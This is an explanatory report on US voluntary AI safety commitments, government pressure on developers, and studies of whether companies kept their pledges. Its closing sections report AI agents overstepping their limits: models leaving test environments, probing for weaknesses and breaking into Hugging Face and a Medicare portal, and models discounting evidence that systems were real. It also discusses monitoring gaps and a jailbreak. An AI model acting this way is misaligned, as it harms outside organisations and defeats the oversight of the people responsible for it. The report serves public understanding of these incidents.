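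Households can also pay more even when a data centre pays its own bill in full. Where power plants sell into a regional market, a jump in demand raises the price for everybody until someone builds new plants. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of securing capacity for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. New supply from the companies would lower the price, but a large gas plant takes years to build, while a data centre can open in less than two.

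The White House can't enforce the pledge, since state commissions regulate what most households pay for electricity. State regulation does make it easier to check whether companies keep this pledge than whether they keep a promise about model safety, because utilities must file their rates and many of their large contracts with the commissions, usually in public. The best evidence that such terms work comes from a binding rule that predates the pledge. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres in the utility AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. Requests for power there then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had apparently requested a lot of power they weren't prepared to pay for, and without the rule the utility might have built lines for them at other customers' expense.

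By December 2026 the pledge was nine months old, which was not enough time to build most of the promised power plants. For now, it makes sense to count signed contracts with payment guarantees and compare their length with the life of the equipment.

### The Genesis Mission and the education pledge

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and research facilities of its 17 national laboratories to AI models, so that researchers can use the models to form hypotheses, run simulations and direct automated experiments. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

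Companies joined quickly, and in December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most were memoranda of understanding that set no fixed sum of money or amount of computing. Google DeepMind made one of the more specific offers, giving scientists at all 17 laboratories access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. In February 2026 the department published 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission to work on, from fusion power to new materials.

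The order also gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. That would test whether the platform works, but the goal of doubling productivity in ten years, which means growth of about 7% a year, needs a different measure. Scientists don't agree on what to count. Papers are easy to count but a poor guide to productivity, particularly when AI makes them easier to write. A fairer test would pick some of the 26 challenges, record how long a standard task such as screening a new battery material took in 2025, and repeat the measurement every year.

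The education pledge is older and less demanding. More than 60 companies and other organisations had signed the White House's "Pledge to America's Youth" by its launch on 30 June 2025. They promised to provide resources for AI education over four years, in their choice of money, teaching materials, technology, teacher training or mentoring. The pledge set no minimum, so a small firm could have fulfilled it by donating one set of lesson plans.

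Individual companies later gave specific figures. Around a White House meeting in September 2025, Google described a plan to spend $1 billion over three years on American education and job training, including $150 million in grants for AI education and digital wellbeing. Amazon promised to help four million people learn AI skills, IBM aimed to train two million workers in three years, and OpenAI planned to certify ten million Americans by 2030. Adding these three totals could overstate the number of people reached, because one person could take all three companies' courses and be counted three times. Completing a course also doesn't prove that a person learned much.

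Some of the gifts also benefit the companies that give them. Microsoft offered American college students a free year of its Office software with the Copilot assistant, which helps the students but may also lead them to pay for a second year. The number of free accounts is therefore at least as good a measure of Microsoft's marketing as it is of education. A school board would learn more by comparing results at schools that used the materials with results at similar schools that did not.

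### A government that promotes the industry it checks

Critics of this arrangement object that officials who want an industry to grow will set weak safety standards for it or hesitate to publish bad news. Congress has accepted this argument before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing to a new agency. The Federal Aviation Administration was legally required to promote air travel as well as keep it safe until 1996, when Congress removed the requirement to promote it after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

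In AI, the same person sometimes does both jobs. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, leads the Genesis Mission and chairs the White House task force on AI education, so he needs companies to contribute models, money and staff. He is also one of the officials whom the NSA's director must consult before deciding which models the June order covers, and he reportedly helped to run CAISI. Even an honest official has a reason to give a company the benefit of the doubt when he needs its help with a flagship programme.

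Defenders of the arrangement reply that the government sees unreleased models only because companies choose to show them. They argue that an agency that treated developers as suspects would see fewer models, see them later, and get less explanation from the engineers who built them. That is a serious point as long as no law compels access. The clearinghouse also depends on goodwill, since no company has to report a flaw to it.

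Testers do need companies' trust, but companies can trust an agency that doesn't promote their products. Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre has received reports of embarrassing flaws since 1988 without any mission to help software firms sell more software. Moussouris objected to putting the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle because researchers and vendors had built decades of trust with that centre and had none with the Treasury. Companies cooperate with the centre because it keeps flaws secret until a patch is ready and understands the subject. An AI testing office could earn trust in the same way while another part of government recruited partners for data centres and schools.

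The comparison is limited because the centre and the vendor usually both want a flaw repaired, whereas a tester who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release wants something that could cost the company billions. Courtesy may not be enough to persuade the company to submit its next model for testing.

Promoting the AI industry hasn't stopped the administration from acting against a leading company. In June 2026 it made Anthropic take two models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. It's harder to tell from one case whether it would do the same to a company it liked better. Separating promotion from oversight wouldn't guarantee independence either. More than 20 years after Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's role in promoting aviation, the agency still let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of those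 planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

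## When a voluntary scheme becomes hard to refuse

No law makes a company sign the Accord, show its models to CAISI or join the framework under the June order. How comfortably it can refuse is a separate matter, and the three schemes differ on the four senses of "voluntary":

| Scheme | No duty to join | Freedom to leave | No penalty for breach | No imposed cost for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
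| The Accord | Yes: Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign | Probably: it has no exit procedure | Yes, in the text, though laws on false statements still apply | Apparently: neither company has publicly suffered for it |
| CAISI testing agreements | Yes: Amazon isn't among the five developers NIST has named | Probably: such memoranda usually allow it | Probably: courts seldom enforce them | Apparently: officials pressed Meta by email, with no known penalty |
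| June 2026 framework | Yes: section 3 authorises no mandatory licensing | Unknown: the text is secret | Unknown, though the order itself sets none | Doubtful: officials had restricted two developers' models before the framework was ready |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because officials seldom announce that they are punishing a refusal. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for clients of the law firm Skadden, found no penalty in the order for staying out. But it warned that a company that declined might have more trouble winning government contracts and getting federal help with cybersecurity. Only the lost contracts would clearly be an imposed cost.

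### Where the pressure comes from

The government is a large customer and can write its own terms into contracts. If a developer refuses the terms, the mildest response is to buy from someone else, which a developer with few federal contracts can ignore. A much harsher response is to stop the government's other suppliers from using the developer's products. Even a developer with few federal contracts can't ignore that, because many big companies sell something to the Pentagon.

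No official can license AI releases in general, but export controls can come close to that for a single model. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export too. A chatbot developer usually doesn't know its users' nationalities, so a ban on foreign users can work as a ban on everyone. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose the licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter, without publishing a rule first. Congress also exempted most export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court.

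An informal request takes officials almost no effort and may leave no public record. How much pressure it puts on a company depends on what the company thinks will happen if it refuses, and the office making the request may not be the one that could act against the company.

The threat of legislation works more slowly. Companies may volunteer so that a law looks unnecessary, or so that Congress copies their version when it does act. But the threat has to be believable, and Trump has shown little interest in a law. Companies can also put pressure on the government. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) blamed a few last-minute calls for the shelving of the order's May draft.

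### The export letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It was a version of the stronger Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to keep users away from Mythos's hacking abilities. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a government directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers that evening. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reported that the directive was an is-informed letter, apparently prompted by worry about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

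Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Bloomberg reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the security concern, and officials gave only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The worry was reasonable, because a reliable way around a model's safeguards matters a lot if they are all that keeps the public from using its hacking abilities.

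Anthropic replied that this technique wasn't reliable or general. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases.

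Outside opinion was divided. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who couldn't tell whether the government was trying to punish Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic, saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

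On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, the department lifted the controls on both models. The letter got a result in 18 days. Whether that justified taking two products away from everyone depends on how dangerous the technique was, and the government hasn't published a finding that would let outsiders judge.

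Anthropic was already cooperating voluntarily. It had a testing agreement dating from 2024, and in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards by attacking them. This cooperation gave it no assurance that the government would leave the model on sale, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

### The request to OpenAI

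On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, neither of which has the power to stop a release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

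The plan covered 20 partners, and Altman wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. That went further than the June order, under which the developer and the government choose early recipients together. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after government testing.

OpenAI said a staggered release wasn't its preferred way to launch a model, though Altman told staff it was the best route to a wide release as soon as possible. A White House official, quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one.

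Both accounts could be true. No law required OpenAI to get permission, but less than two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a model it was worried about. Tom's Hardware reported a source's claim that the US government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If anyone mentioned consequences at the same time, "request" is the wrong word. Neither side has published what the officials said.

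### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

In the third case, the government pushed a company to drop a safety limit it had set for itself. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

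According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. As Judge Rita Lin observed, the first threat implies that the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies that it is essential.

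Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had just called the company an unacceptable threat, emailed Amodei about the contract on the morning of 4 March, writing "I think we are very close here."

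The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that kept a say over lawful military uses, and Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended that concern on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Anthropic answered that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, that it had offered to help the department switch suppliers, and that it couldn't technically access a model once the department was running it. The government didn't dispute the last point in Lin's court.

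The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite answers:

- In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a hearing first, and that the statute didn't allow the designation.
- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to pause the designation under the second statute, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, in words quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and rejected the free speech claim.

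Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the second case, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can apparently keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run for it, but can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott.

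The test of an imposed cost would draw the line in roughly the same place. Even Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer likewise told the appeals judges in May that a dissatisfied customer can simply not buy, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But telling thousands of other firms not to buy is a different act. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, which the company expected to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect.

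The case also suggests that government pressure does not necessarily make AI companies safer, because officials can use the same contracts to demand more testing or fewer limits.

### How a promise gains legal force

A company that makes a voluntary promise can become legally answerable for it later in at least three ways.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A company's first case usually ends in an order to stop, and the large fines come if the company breaks that order. For example, the commission accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, put it under an order in 2012, and in 2019 obtained a $5 billion penalty for violating that order.

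The commission has used this power on AI products. In late 2024 it acted against Evolv over claims about what its AI scanners could detect at school entrances, and against IntelliVision over the claim that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Both cases concerned how well a product worked. The commission has brought no public case against a frontier developer for deceiving customers by breaking a safety pledge. Such a case looks unlikely soon, because the AI Action Plan calls for a review of the commission's earlier cases for legal theories that burden AI innovation.

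Under securities law, investors can sue over a false statement of fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Courts usually dismiss vague optimism such as "we take safety seriously" as "puffery", but a company could be liable for falsely saying that "an outside firm tested every model before release". The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public, as Anthropic confidentially filed to do in June. Buyers who sue over a serious falsehood in the offering documents don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't, which again was a false claim about AI rather than a broken safety promise.

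The last way is a negligence suit by someone the product has hurt. The victim must show that the company didn't take reasonable care, and can cite the company's own pledge or its competitors' practices as evidence of what was reasonable. Neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about, and the court held the owners responsible even though most tugs carried no radio. An AI company could likewise keep every promise in the Accord and still lose. A company that never signed could also lose, because a jury might compare it with those that did. After the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that popular voluntary frameworks tend to "harden into de facto standards of care".

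Negligence has come closest to being tested in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed the safety testing of an earlier model. But their claims of negligence and defective design don't depend on the White House pledges, and no court appears to have held a developer liable on the basis of those pledges.

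Specific promises carry the most legal risk, so a company's lawyers will prefer wording as general as the Accord's. A safe harbour, which protects a company that follows a named standard, would give them a reason to be more exact.

### Persuasion and coercion after *NRA v. Vullo*

The leading case on informal pressure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, shortly after a school shooting in Florida. It said she told them that her department would take less interest in their unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court assumed these allegations were true because the case had not gone to trial.

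It ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid free speech claim. Officials may argue, criticise and try to persuade. They may not behave in a way that a person could reasonably take, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four things that courts look at:

- the official's choice of words and tone
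- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the listener took the words as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

An offer can be as coercive as a threat, since Vullo had offered Lloyd's leniency.

Suppose a Commerce Department official phones Marlowe, the imaginary developer of Kestrel, a week before Kestrel's release. She says her testers got round its safeguards and asks Marlowe to wait two weeks, but leaves the decision to the company. Her department runs export controls, so Marlowe will listen carefully. But she hasn't threatened anything, and a court would probably call this persuasion.

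Now suppose she adds, "I'd hate to see Kestrel go the way of Fable." She has mentioned a bad consequence that her department can bring about. If the minutes of Marlowe's next board meeting show that it delayed the release because it feared an export letter, all four considerations point towards coercion.

Marlowe could still lose, because *Vullo* protects speech and a delayed product launch may not involve any. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, but it is unsettled whether releasing an AI model counts. Marlowe would have a much better case if the official offered to forget about export controls once the company deleted a blog post criticising the government's tests. That would be an attempt to suppress criticism, much like the alleged bargain with Lloyd's.

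This question is unsettled, and courts have disagreed about it in the dispute with the Pentagon. Lin cited *Vullo* when she rejected the government's argument that a quarrel over contract terms involved no protected speech, but the D.C. Circuit saw no violation of free speech in the same events.

A developer that sues and wins on the principle may still gain little. An appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 because Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. A developer that expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model also has a strong reason not to sue.

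### Effective pressure or regulation without appeal

Supporters of opt-in schemes can argue that this pressure makes the schemes work. If companies could refuse without consequences, the schemes would attract mainly those that meant to behave well anyway. Within a month of the June order, and without any new law, the government had secured extra safeguards on one powerful model and a testing period before the wide release of another. By comparison, NIST took 18 months to write the Risk Management Framework.

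Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, called the same weeks "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process. On this view, the government is already regulating AI, but without the safeguards that regulation normally gives companies and the public. Anthropic received an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, while OpenAI received a request and kept 20 customers. The difference in treatment may have an innocent explanation, since Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 wasn't. But Anthropic was in court against the administration at the time, and outsiders can't rule out that this affected how it was treated.

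The supporters are right that pressure got results in June, but it didn't need to be so obscure. A company can fix a problem sooner if the government tells it in writing what the problem is, and having a deadline and someone to appeal to doesn't weaken its reasons to comply. An administration could offer much of this now, though only Congress could guarantee it under the next president.

Informal pressure may also make companies more open to binding law. When Anthropic announced that it was taking Fable offline, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

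## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Researchers and journalists have had to check whether companies keep their White House pledges, and the wording of the pledges makes this difficult. In 2023, for example, the companies promised to protect children. A company might do that by blocking abusive images or by monitoring how young children use its chatbot, but the text includes no standard for judging whether it has done enough. A promise to have outsiders test each major model before release is much easier to judge because it requires a specific action.

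Outsiders also see mostly what companies choose to publish, which can differ from what they do. Scoring companies on their publications can therefore rank a careless company with a reassuring page about security above one that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose its methods.

### The 2025 study of the White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far. It splits the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the pledge's wording, such as whether a company had an insider threat programme and whether it reported the results of its safety tests. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, including Apple, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest with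 their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17% according to the paper's summary and 23% according to its table of results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, since the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero but the table gives it full marks. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

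Companies scored highest on watermarks and other marks of origin, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically got full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any of the promises.

A zero in this study means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and most of the promises didn't require companies to publish any. Wang and colleagues accept that a company can weaken its security by revealing too much about it. Some companies that scored zero for securing their model weights may therefore protect them well.

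The scores can also be too generous. The researchers used only what the companies had published, so a newspaper report of a broken promise couldn't lower a score. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. For example, Meta earned its point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

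### Later assessments with other methods

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed a different set of promises, companies' safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

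Researchers graded what the companies' frameworks promise but didn't test whether companies follow them. They concluded that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Mistral, which got the lowest score, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add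 their own safety controls.

| Company | Share of 2023 promises with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Risk governance in its framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% | Not graded |
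| Meta | 67% | 15% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 23% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

All three assessments place Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, and none gives any company close to full marks. Their results differ most for Google. Google had published much of what the White House text called for, but its framework barely describes who in the company can overrule whom. The Future of Life Institute also couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

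This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate inspections would be, because all three groups depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that writes a lot about safety therefore has an advantage in each group's assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the shortage of public information and the absence of standardised external audits as an obstacle.

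The framework scores provide a baseline for judging the Accord. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave none of its six future signatories more than 25% for internal audit of AI risks, and three of them got zero. Only OpenAI's framework described a board committee with real authority over such risks. If all six companies describe a working internal audit and a working board committee of this kind by the end of 2027, the Accord may have contributed to the change, though new state laws could also explain it.

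### What the companies would have done anyway

A company can score highly even if its pledge changed nothing. Suppose one company scores 80% and would have scored the same without signing, while another scores 40% and would otherwise have scored 10%. The pledge raised only the second company's score, but the first company looks like the success. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without the pledges, and nobody appears to have scored them on these questions before July 2023.

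Many companies seem to have promised what they were already inclined to do. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Keeping some promises also benefits the companies themselves. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which is useful to the public but also advertises the models.

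Comparing signatories with other companies doesn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. xAI made no pledge in 2023 and has poor grades, but a company less interested in safety work is probably less likely to sign. Low scores among signatories don't prove that the pledges were useless either, since those companies might have done even less without them.

### Promises that companies changed or missed

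Promises to produce something specific by a set date are the easiest to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies began signing a commitment to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Twenty eventually signed, but eight of them still hadn't published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still lacked a full framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026.

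Some companies did publish the safety frameworks they had promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them announced in 2025. xAI, which was among the late companies, published a draft in February 2025. It said it would release a revised version within three months, but took six.

Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about when the duty to report begins. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until weeks later, explaining that the first release had been "experimental". That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it didn't consider the model frontier. The 2023 pledge required reports on significant new models that were more powerful than earlier ones, so OpenAI had a reasonable defence. Google's defence was weaker because people outside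 the company were already using its model.

Even a commitment with a numerical target can be hard to verify. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research, over four years, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible after ten months and said it would integrate the work into its other research. Former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to its share. OpenAI could in theory still meet the target by July 2027, but outsiders would have no way to confirm it.

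The most important changes are to promises to pause unilaterally if models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but removed that promise from its policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It set conditions for doing so, including announcing any adjustment publicly.

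The companies' argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones end up with the most advanced models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Stelling and colleagues also warned that companies which measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. One company might relax a safeguard because it believes a rival has done so, and the rival might then cite that decision to relax its own, without either breaking its written policy.

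### Where companies did more than they had promised

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse before it had established that the model was capable enough to need them. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although no White House pledge required that. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results, including unflattering ones.

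Some companies have helped outsiders check on them. Wang and colleagues praised a web page on which Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each one. In October 2024 the company also reported lapses in following its own policy, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. The delay was trivial, but outsiders would probably never have discovered it.

These steps show that companies are willing to do more than they pledged, but they can stop the additional work without breaking a commitment. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised to keep testing each other's models, so a customer who relied on that testing could not hold them to it.

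### AI agents that entered outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but the immediate damage was limited. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

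OpenAI at first saw the episode mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company later attributed it to models resorting to improper methods to solve hard tasks, and called it the most severe such case it had found. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this, because it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

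The *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident because they worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests (opening reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

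The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen the messages, and OpenAI's own technical report, summarised in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), supports part of the story. In May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as May, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

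Other developers soon reported incidents too. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission during testing, as Mascellino noted. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In September, Anthropic assessed their behaviour as misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta disclosed a similar testing incident in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, The Indian Express reported.

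The companies probably didn't break their 2023 promises to the White House in these incidents. They had promised to test new models for hacking ability before release, and several of the break-ins happened during such tests. The drafters had treated testing as a safeguard and included no promise to keep the tests contained. The Accord covers a model that hacks an outside system, but the companies signed it after these incidents.

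The number of disclosed cases is a poor way to rank the companies. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records, and it kept publishing after the first headlines, with 19 cases by mid-October. A company that hasn't searched its records will have less to report, so having few or no disclosures doesn't show that its models are safer.

### The Medicare breach and the Accord's four layers

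One of the cases OpenAI found in its records involved the Australian government. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together much of what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

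- 18 June, or 19 June in Australia: the agent gets into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach after reviewing billions of old training and test runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- 11 September: the agency's staff read the email in their daily check.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a security flaw.
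- 24 September: the government announces the breach.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Australian government was also slow, as the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

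OpenAI failed twice in the 84 days between the break-in and the email. It took about 55 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency.

If the Accord had been in force in June, its first layer, internal controls, would have had the best chance of catching the breach. OpenAI later found the case in its own records, so it already had the information it needed. A monitor that checked agents' actions as they happened could have stopped the agent or raised an alarm the same morning. The Accord calls for monitoring during training and deployment but doesn't specify how soon actions must be reviewed, so a review two months later would arguably count as monitoring.

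The internal team in the second layer might have helped before the breach by asking why an agent with reduced safeguards was working on the open internet, and who would notice if it misbehaved. OpenAI's staff had seen agents break internet access rules in May. But a team without the power to stop a test might have got the same answer as the two employees who emailed the executives.

An external auditor would probably not have caught this break-in, because auditors check samples periodically and this was one run among billions. A good auditor could have reported that OpenAI left too many runs unchecked for weeks. But if OpenAI intended to review old runs only after something had gone wrong, its controls were "operating as intended" and would have passed the audit.

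The board committee could have made the most difference after 12 August, because its members would have been well placed to ask whether anyone had told the Australians. But the Accord only requires them to make sure that the company fixes the problems its teams and auditors report. OpenAI could have done that by improving its monitoring, without contacting anyone in Canberra.

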